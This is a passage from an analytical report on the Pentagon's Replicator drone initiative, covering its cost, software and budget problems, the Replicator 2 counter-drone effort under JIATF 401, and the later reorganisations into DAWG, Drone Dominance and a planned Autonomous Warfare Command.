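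The Journal also reported that prices had risen. A budget of $300 million buys 2,000 drones at $150,000 each but only 1,500 at $200,000, so a price rise of that size could make the program miss a target it would otherwise have met. Kumar said American drones cost roughly $150,000 to $200,000 and that the department should aim for $10,000 to $50,000. A small production batch would also have given officials a real price to plan with.

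Finally, the department had found no software that could reliably direct drones from many manufacturers together. If ten types of drone each use their own message format, engineers who link them pair by pair need 45 connections. With one shared format they need only ten, but every company must adopt it. The work also gets harder as the group grows, and Kumar said the technology becomes much more complex above about 30 drones. Engineers can find such limits by testing mixed groups of air and sea drones, adding more each time and jamming their radios. DIU planned tests of increasing difficulty, but they were still under way in August 2025.

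Kumar regretted starting late on software. When Hicks promised "multiple thousands" in 2023, Kumar said, "we all went to hardware", but software turned out to be the harder problem. Without the software, commanders could still use drones in ones and twos, as the Army brigade did, but not as the coordinated mass that was supposed to offset China's numbers.

The Defense Post's *Pentagon’s Plan to Field AI-Powered Drones on the Battlefield Hits Snags* reports that some of the Journal's sources blamed the military for pushing systems that were not ready, while others thought such setbacks normal for an ambitious programme. Kumar told the Brookings audience that the testers were "blowing up some boats" and that this was the point of testing. That is a fair answer for a prototype, but it is less convincing for boats that the department had already bought to use. William Hartung, a critic of Pentagon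 spending quoted by Responsible Statecraft, asked how the department could test new technologies adequately before buying them in bulk.

### Factories, budgets and politics

Even the mature products were being made in small numbers at first. Kumar recalled, with some uncertainty, that AeroVironment was making Switchblades only "in the single digits" when Replicator began, though she did not say over what period. In March 2025 the company told investors that high winds and wildfires in southern California had shut down some of its manufacturing and disrupted its supplies. Hicks and Sherman mention this as a possible cause of delay, but note that AeroVironment was only one of several suppliers. Batteries were another weak point. Allen said that many of the smaller suppliers depend on minerals from abroad, and that China and Malaysia process almost all of those minerals.

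Hicks and Sherman put more weight on the budget delays in Congress, which can hold up orders and leave manufacturers less time to fill them. Kumar, however, said the team had not seen money as the constraint when it planned Replicator. Late budgets could explain part of the shortfall in deliveries, but not why a boat had too little range.

People interviewed by The Washington Times, most of them anonymous, gave several other explanations. Some in industry said the acquisition system was too slow to turn contracts into fielded equipment in the time allowed. Others blamed DIU for favouring new firms whose products were still prototypes. A former defence official said the Trump administration treated Replicator as "an extremely low priority" when it took office in January 2025. Another said that the services bought fewer drones during the transition and that DIU had to make up the difference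 with its own purchases.

The last of these claims is the most useful because it could be checked against purchase records. It also fits the initiative's design, which depended on the services to do most of the buying. Hegseth praised Replicator in his June testimony, but the services could still have reduced their orders.

### Did Replicator change how the department buys?

Doug Beck, who ran DIU until he resigned in August 2025, told The Washington Times that half of DIU's work was delivering equipment and the other half was helping the department "build the muscle necessary to do that again and again". He pointed to the broad procurement overhaul Hegseth announced in November 2025, which included abolishing the department's formal process for approving requirements. But calls for reform are much older than Replicator, and one advisory panel made 93 recommendations in 2019, so Hegseth had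 other reasons to act.

Troops had some of the first batch of systems by May 2024, five months after Hicks approved it. Greenwalt estimated that the normal route takes eight to ten years, but the only system the department named from that batch was the Switchblade 600, which the Army already used. Delivering that weapon meant expanding an existing purchase, which is much easier than bringing in something new.

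Without Replicator, the Army would probably have bought some Switchblades anyway, though perhaps fewer and later. The case that Replicator made a difference is stronger for the Navy. Allen said that the Navy already "kind of wanted" an uncrewed fleet, and that Replicator gave it a mandate to change how it bought one. The Navy and DIU used open competitions to find boats and the software to coordinate them. Allen expects the Navy to have probably the world's largest fleet of uncrewed surface vessels by the late 2020s. Replicator may have mattered most for the shared software, because no single service was responsible for making every service's drones work together. The Journal found the least success in that area.

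The department had already shown that it could speed up purchases without a public target. In April 2022, sixteen months before Hicks announced Replicator, it started the Competitive Advantage Pathfinder, a small team that removed obstacles from promising programmes. According to the department's figures, the team helped selected programmes reach the field an average of two to four years earlier. Shanaberger drew on that work when she proposed Replicator. Some of the gains credited to Replicator might therefore have come from expanding the earlier effort.

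Drone purchases have since grown much larger. In September 2026 the department planned to buy about 60,000 drones from the winners of the second competition in its Drone Dominance Program (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest 'Gauntlet' for Drone Dominance Program*). The Army said in November 2025 that it wanted at least a million drones within two to three years. Kumar said that investment in such systems was "near zero" before Hicks started Replicator, and Hicks and Sherman are confident that the initiative helped lay the foundation for this growth.

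The timing fits their claim, but the war in Ukraine was pushing the department in the same direction throughout. A later programme that reused Replicator's contracts, test data or staff would be stronger evidence. The Journal reported, in the same critical article, that other Pentagon efforts were using Replicator's approach. Allen said the services had become comfortable running open competitions and working with new firms. But by November 2025, Hegseth appeared to have sidelined the committees that had driven Replicator, according to The Washington Times.

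At Brookings, an audience member asked how much faster the department could move if Congress ordered fifty Replicators at once. Allen thought the services were on course for five or six without special attention from senior leaders. He thought fifty would require more skilled managers than the department had and more time than any deputy secretary could give.

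## Replicator 2 and the organisations that took over

Hicks had promised that the department would use the Replicator process again, and it picked the next problem while still buying the first drones. On 27 September 2024 Lloyd Austin, then Secretary of Defense, chose protection against small drones as the focus of Replicator 2. His memo, *Replicator 2 Direction and Execution*, covered "our most critical installations and force concentrations".

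Attacks abroad help to explain the choice. In January 2024 an Iranian-made drone hit Tower 22, a base in Jordan. It killed three American troops and injured dozens more, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, noted after Austin's announcement. Axios' *Future of Defense Thought Bubble* adds that the Navy had used more than $1 billion worth of munitions against attacks by the Houthis, an armed group in Yemen. Replicator 1 was supposed to impose this kind of expense on China.

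### A more open choice and a later clock

Hicks had kept the subject of the first round from most of the department until the eve of her speech. For the second, officials spent several months comparing known gaps in military capabilities. According to *Small-drone defense is next in Pentagon's Replicator buying push* (Albon, 2024), they wanted an urgent need that would benefit from senior leaders' backing, and Hicks discussed the search with Defense News in June 2024.

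The services then helped decide what to protect. In Defense Daily's *Protecting Domestic DoD Assets A Major Focus Of Second Replicator Tranche*, Major General David Stewart, who ran the department's joint counter-drone office, said they were checking which sites needed defending and what each required. He said most of the effort would go to bases in the United States. The services therefore had the notice they had lacked in 2023.

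Austin told Hicks and Admiral Grady to prepare a plan for the fiscal 2026 budget request. He expected better protection within 24 months of Congress approving the money. If Congress had approved it when that fiscal year began, in October 2025, the deadline would have been October 2027. A late budget would postpone this deadline, whereas in Replicator 1 a late budget had used up part of the schedule. The memo does not specify which approval starts the 24 months if the money comes through several laws, so outsiders would struggle to tell whether the department was late.

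The goal was also vague. Austin asked for "meaningfully improved" protection but gave no number of systems or sites. Omitting a number avoids rewarding the department for buying equipment that does not help. However, Austin did not ask for a record of how many intruding drones each base detected and stopped before and after the purchases, which would be needed to check whether protection had improved.

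He assigned DIU to lead the work in collaboration with the under secretary for acquisition, who was already the senior official for counter-drone matters. The services would do most of the development and buying, and Hicks's steering group would oversee the plan.

### Defending a base at home

A commander in a Pacific war could treat most unknown drones approaching a base as hostile, but a drone approaching a base in the United States may belong to a hobbyist, a delivery company or a spy. If guards first detect a drone two kilometres away, flying at 100 kilometres an hour, they have 72 seconds before it reaches the fence to work out what it is and whether they are allowed to stop it.

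*One year in, America's counter-drone task force* (Vincent, 2026) reports hundreds of mysterious drone flights around the country over the past few years, including some over sensitive bases. Several remain publicly unexplained. Officials are trying to build a national surveillance network so that an agency tracking a drone can warn the next agency in its path.

In a speech that Vincent also reports, Bryan Stevens of the FBI said that drones are a matter for soldiers in the Middle East but for the police in New Jersey. A military base may have equipment that the local police lack, but it doesn't have their authority beyond its fence, and a drone can photograph a runway from there.

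The department's inspector general found that "unclear and inconsistent policies" inside the fence had also left important bases exposed. Officials later put the counter-drone policies into a single document that explains what commanders may do in and around their perimeters, according to the U.S. Army's *JIATF-401 marks 100 days of counter-drone operations*. The inspector general closed the first recommendation from its review in February 2026. Guards also need to practise applying the new rules within a minute or so.

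Stopping the drone can also endanger people on the ground. A five-kilogram drone that loses power at 120 metres could hit the ground at up to about 175 kilometres an hour, ignoring air resistance. Bullets that miss it will also fall to the ground. This risk may be acceptable on a remote island, but many American bases have houses and roads beside them.

### One task force for counter-drone work

In August 2025 Hegseth gave the counter-drone work to a new body under the Army, Joint Interagency Task Force 401 (JIATF 401). *Hegseth calls for anti-drone task force* (Olay, 2025) reports that he directed Army Secretary Daniel Driscoll to set it up. *Defense memo orders JIATF 401 under Army leadership to fast-track acquisition* (Defense-Aerospace, 2025) reports that the order also closed Stewart's office once the task force was in place. The same memo moved Replicator 2's resources to the task force,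 according to the Congressional Research Service.

The change was meant to fix the divided authority in Austin's plan. Brigadier General Matt Ross, who leads the task force, can buy equipment and coordinate with the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security. His team used Replicator 2 to draw up a ranked list of sites to protect.

The task force announced its first Replicator 2 purchase, two DroneHunter F700s made by Fortem Technologies, on 11 January 2026. The Pentagon's *Joint Interagency Task Force Announces First Replicator 2 Purchase* explains how they work. Radar and AI software find and track a small, low-flying drone. The DroneHunter, itself a drone, catches it in a tethered net and tows it to a chosen spot. This should prevent anything from falling on bystanders, and it preserves the captured drone for investigators to examine.

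The DroneHunter is meant for the two smallest classes of drone, which weigh up to about 25 kilograms, according to Roaten in *New C-UAS task force makes first acquisition*. An interceptor towing one drone cannot chase another, so a pair of them suits a lone intruder much better than a swarm. MeriTalk reported that the task force did not disclose the price. The task force expected delivery by April but did not mention in its purchase announcements that spring whether the two interceptors had arrived.

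### Larger orders, mostly unfunded

By late February, Joint Interagency Task Force 401 had made more than $30 million in rapid purchases and had renamed Replicator 2 "Domestic Shield", according to its *Joint Interagency Task Force Marks 6 Months* (2026). It then spent $6.1 million on 210 rifle sights that track drones for the shooter and one Titan Cerberus XL, a counter-drone system from AeroVironment. The sights cost at most about $29,000 each. In the Department of War's *Joint Interagency Task Force Awards Critical Counter-UAS Contract*, Ross said the purchase "does not solve that problem" of building a layered defence but is a step in the right direction.

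He wanted sensors spread over a wide area, live tracking, and several ways to stop a drone, including some that don't involve shooting. The task force was also connecting sensors and weapons through Lattice, a command system, so that a radar at one site could help defenders at another. Replicator 1 had struggled with a similar software problem, but these sensors and weapons mostly stay in fixed places and can use reliable communications.

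Most of the new money soon went to Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran. The Department of War's *Joint Task Force Commits Over $600 Million to Procure New Counter-UAS Capability* lists $350 million for that campaign, $100 million for protecting the football World Cup, and $158 million for Domestic Shield, the new name for Replicator 2. Replicator 2 therefore received only about a quarter of the total, although the World Cup equipment was to move to bases and other important sites after the tournament.

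The task force also opened an online marketplace where units and other agencies can order equipment it has approved. The first four purchases totalled $13 million (Scher, 2026, *Counter-UAS Marketplace Streamlines Acquisition, First Purchases Total $13 Million*). Some of that equipment was for Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, so not all of those orders were part of Replicator 2 either.

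In July the technology company CACI won a three-year contract worth up to $500 million for its SkyValor system. The government has not promised to order that much. Bennet (2026) reports in *CACI Lands $500M IDIQ for Counter-UAS Support* that the task force had ordered four SkyValor units under a separate contract.

In September, the task force and the Army announced ten more contracts with ceilings totalling $4.15 billion, of which the government had committed only $50 million, or about 1.2 percent, according to *Pentagon task force, Army announce billions in counter-drone tech awards* (Lawrence, 2026). The rest depended on Congress. Ross argued that large ceilings help companies raise money for production before orders come, which addresses the complaint that manufacturers made about Replicator 1 in 2023. But a company that builds a stockpile on this basis bears the loss if Congress provides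 less.

### Replicator 1 moves to special operations

In November 2025 the Pentagon told The Washington Times (2025) that the entire Replicator 1 portfolio had moved from DIU to a different organisation, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG). The new group was part of US Special Operations Command, which trains and equips the military's special forces. Lieutenant General Francis Donovan became the group's director.

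DAWG inherited Replicator's work, a move meant to speed up buying and fielding drones for particular missions. Defense One's opinion article *The Pentagon's $54 billion bet on autonomous warfare* also presents DAWG as a solution to Replicator's lack of a permanent home and its own budget.

Two former defence officials doubted that a new structure would help, telling The Washington Times that DAWG risked meeting the same problems the Replicator team had already worked through. One hoped DAWG would remember that established contractors often cannot expand production quickly, whereas newer firms with venture capital can. Special Operations Command is also much smaller than the forces that Replicator 1 was meant to equip.

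In the same statement, the Pentagon denied that Replicator had been a model for Hegseth's procurement reforms and called it "one of many case studies" of how the department used to bypass its own system. That contradicts Beck's suggestion that Replicator had helped change how the department buys. The denial does not settle the question, because a new administration has little reason to credit its predecessor, but it does show that officials were no longer trying to repeat the method under Hicks's name.

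The software work continued. Under Replicator, DIU had already chosen seven companies to connect different makers' drones, though Defense One describes DAWG's interest in software that can run on any cheap drone as a change from Replicator. Shield AI is now adapting Hivemind, its AI pilot software, for the Low-Cost Uncrewed Combat Attack System (LUCAS), a one-way attack drone much larger than the small quadcopters that infantry units carry.

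### Drone Dominance

The department buys those smaller drones mainly through a separate effort, Drone Dominance. It grew out of President Trump's June 2025 order and a memo that July in which Hegseth promised to arm combat units with cheap American-made drones. Klare (2025), in *Pentagon Pursues ‘High-Low’ Approach to Drone Procurement*, describes this as the low end of a strategy that combines huge numbers of disposable drones with fewer expensive ones.

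Like Replicator 1, Drone Dominance aims for large numbers of drones, but it did not take over the Replicator portfolio. It also chooses products differently. Companies enter their drones in a series of scheduled flying contests, and the department buys from the winners. A contest can show that a drone has too little range before the department orders thousands, if the test conditions resemble those in which troops will use it.

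Amol Parikh, co-chief executive of Doodle Labs, praised the programme's "structure" in Axios' *Future of Defense* and said that Drone Dominance was helping the United States catch up with the Ukrainian market. Several competitors are his customers, so he has an interest in the programme's success. Ukraine reportedly uses 9,000 drones a day, according to Axios. At that rate, the 60,000 drones the department planned to buy after the second contest would last Ukraine less than a week.

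### The $54 billion request

DAWG's budget for fiscal 2026 was $225.9 million. For fiscal 2027 the administration requested $54.6 billion, about 240 times as much. Congress must appropriate the money before the department can obligate it by signing contracts and then spend it by paying the bills. None of the amounts below is a record of payments.

| Purpose | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic Shield, spring 2026 | $158 million | Committed by JIATF 401 |
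| Ten counter-drone contracts, September 2026 | Up to $4.15 billion | $50 million obligated |
| DAWG, fiscal 2026 | $225.9 million | Allocated in the budget |
| DAWG, fiscal 2027, ordinary budget | About $1 billion | Requested |
| DAWG, fiscal 2027, reconciliation | About $53.6 billion | Requested |

Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says*, breaks down the $53.6 billion request but attributes it to Drone Dominance. The request includes $16.9 billion, less than a third of the total, to buy uncrewed systems. Another $14.4 billion is for stopping enemy uncrewed systems, $13.5 billion for supplying forces under attack, $4.5 billion for software that lets drones work together, and $4.3 billion for staff and supporting systems.

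The roughly $50 billion in reconciliation money that Hegseth sought in October is probably part of DAWG's $54.6 billion request, though Oliverio treats the two as separate. Defense One reports that only $1 billion of the request was in the ordinary budget, which leaves $53.6 billion for reconciliation. Adding Hegseth's figure to the request would probably count most of that money twice.

Reconciliation would give DAWG up to five years to commit the funds, according to Defense One. DAWG needs the extra time because it handled $225.9 million the year before and does not have enough contracting officers, lawyers and managers to handle $54 billion in one year. But Hegseth called the money a one-time investment, so about 98 percent of the request would do little to fix Replicator's lack of steady funding, since factories, crews and repairs need money every year.

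Congress might not provide the drone funding. In June, *‘A terrible risk’* (Novelly, 2026) reported that Senate appropriators doubted there would be another defence reconciliation bill. *Pentagon Weighs Cutting Legacy Weapons to Fund Drones* (Smith, 2026) reports that the department would consider cutting expensive conventional weapons to protect its drone spending if the bill failed. That would revive the argument over which programmes should pay for drones, with far more money at stake.

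Congress began fiscal 2027 with a continuing resolution that ran until mid-December. If it held DAWG to the previous year's rate, the group would have about $47 million for those eleven weeks. The Senate's defence appropriations bill was still a draft on 19 November (Lawrence, 2026, *Appropriators slash Trump’s $17B Golden Dome request in draft bill*). The committee warned that relying on reconciliation threatened the success of Golden Dome, a missile defence programme. DAWG's request also relies on reconciliation.

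Defense One also reports worry in Congress that the department's directive on autonomous weapons is inadequate for thousands of them. It argues that people could not supervise each one. This objection goes too far, because the directive does not require a person to approve each shot. But officials still have to decide how much an officer must know before releasing a large group of armed drones.

### A manager with power over the services

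On 29 June 2026, Hegseth created the post of portfolio manager for uncrewed systems, reporting to Deputy Secretary Stephen Feinberg. The Department of War's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* (2026) covers aerial drones up to about 600 kilograms, most uncrewed boats, ground vehicles, counter-drone equipment and the software that connects them, but excludes the largest acquisition programmes.

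The directors of DAWG and JIATF 401 kept their jobs and also joined the manager's organisation. The manager oversees both groups' missions and funding, while their staff stay where they were. This puts Replicator's two halves under one official for the first time since they separated in 2025.

Replicator depended on the services to place orders, a weakness that Hicks had accepted and that the new post addresses. The manager can direct changes to the services' drone budgets and tell their contracting offices what to prioritise, within the law. If a service objects to a budget change, Feinberg decides.

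Parts of the arrangement closely resemble Replicator. Feinberg chairs a board that includes the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs and the service secretaries, all of whom had seats on Hicks's steering group. DIU remains the main contact for companies. But the manager has formal authority over programmes and budgets, while Replicator's staff depended heavily on Hicks's personal attention.

That authority also creates a risk, because the official who decides when drones are ready for mass production must also get them into service quickly, and so has a reason not to stop a faulty system. Replicator's short-range boats show why someone outside the buying organisation should be able to insist on more tests.

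When the department released the memo, it would not say whether anyone held the post, even temporarily, according to DefenseScoop's *Hegseth realigning DOD’s scattered unmanned and autonomy work under new drone boss*. Hegseth wanted a list of every programme in the portfolio, with its cost and schedule, within 90 days of an appointment.

### A command for using the drones

The portfolio manager has no authority over military operations, so someone else has to train the crews, develop tactics and use the drones in combat. Novelly (2026) reported in *Senators want a new robot warfare-focused combatant command* that the Senate Armed Services Committee had called in June for a four-star general to lead a new command for robot warfare. Hegseth announced such a command on 30 September.

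The department wants to establish this Autonomous Warfare Command by 1 October 2027 but needs legislation first, according to *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). Until then, a team called Project Agincourt will prepare for it, led by DIU director Owen West and Max Strasiser, a senior enlisted Navy SEAL. They are to bring engineers and troops together so that units can suggest changes and receive improved drones quickly. Each service will also create career paths for specialists in autonomous systems.

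This would address the problem of drones arriving before a unit has trained people to use them. It would also require troops that the other services may want to keep. Myers (2026) reports in *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command* that the start-up money depends on the same doubtful reconciliation bill.

DAWG changed again before the command existed. On 13 October Colonel Michael Penn said that it had recently become Joint Task Force-Autonomous Warfare, which reports directly to the portfolio manager. *U.S. military debuts new Task Force Easy* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Penn leads Task Force Easy, a team that originally worked under DAWG. The team improves small attack drones and ground vehicles, sets training standards and helps test how drones can work together.

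Task Force Easy has an organisational link to Replicator through DAWG, but it concentrates on the small drones that Drone Dominance also buys. Penn said the effort was "not just about buying 1,000 drones" but about learning from them and improving them faster. The department has not said whether his parent organisation will join the new command in 2027. Replicator 1 has passed from DIU to DAWG and then to a joint task force in little more than a year, so it still lacks the permanent home that the move to DAWG was meant to provide.
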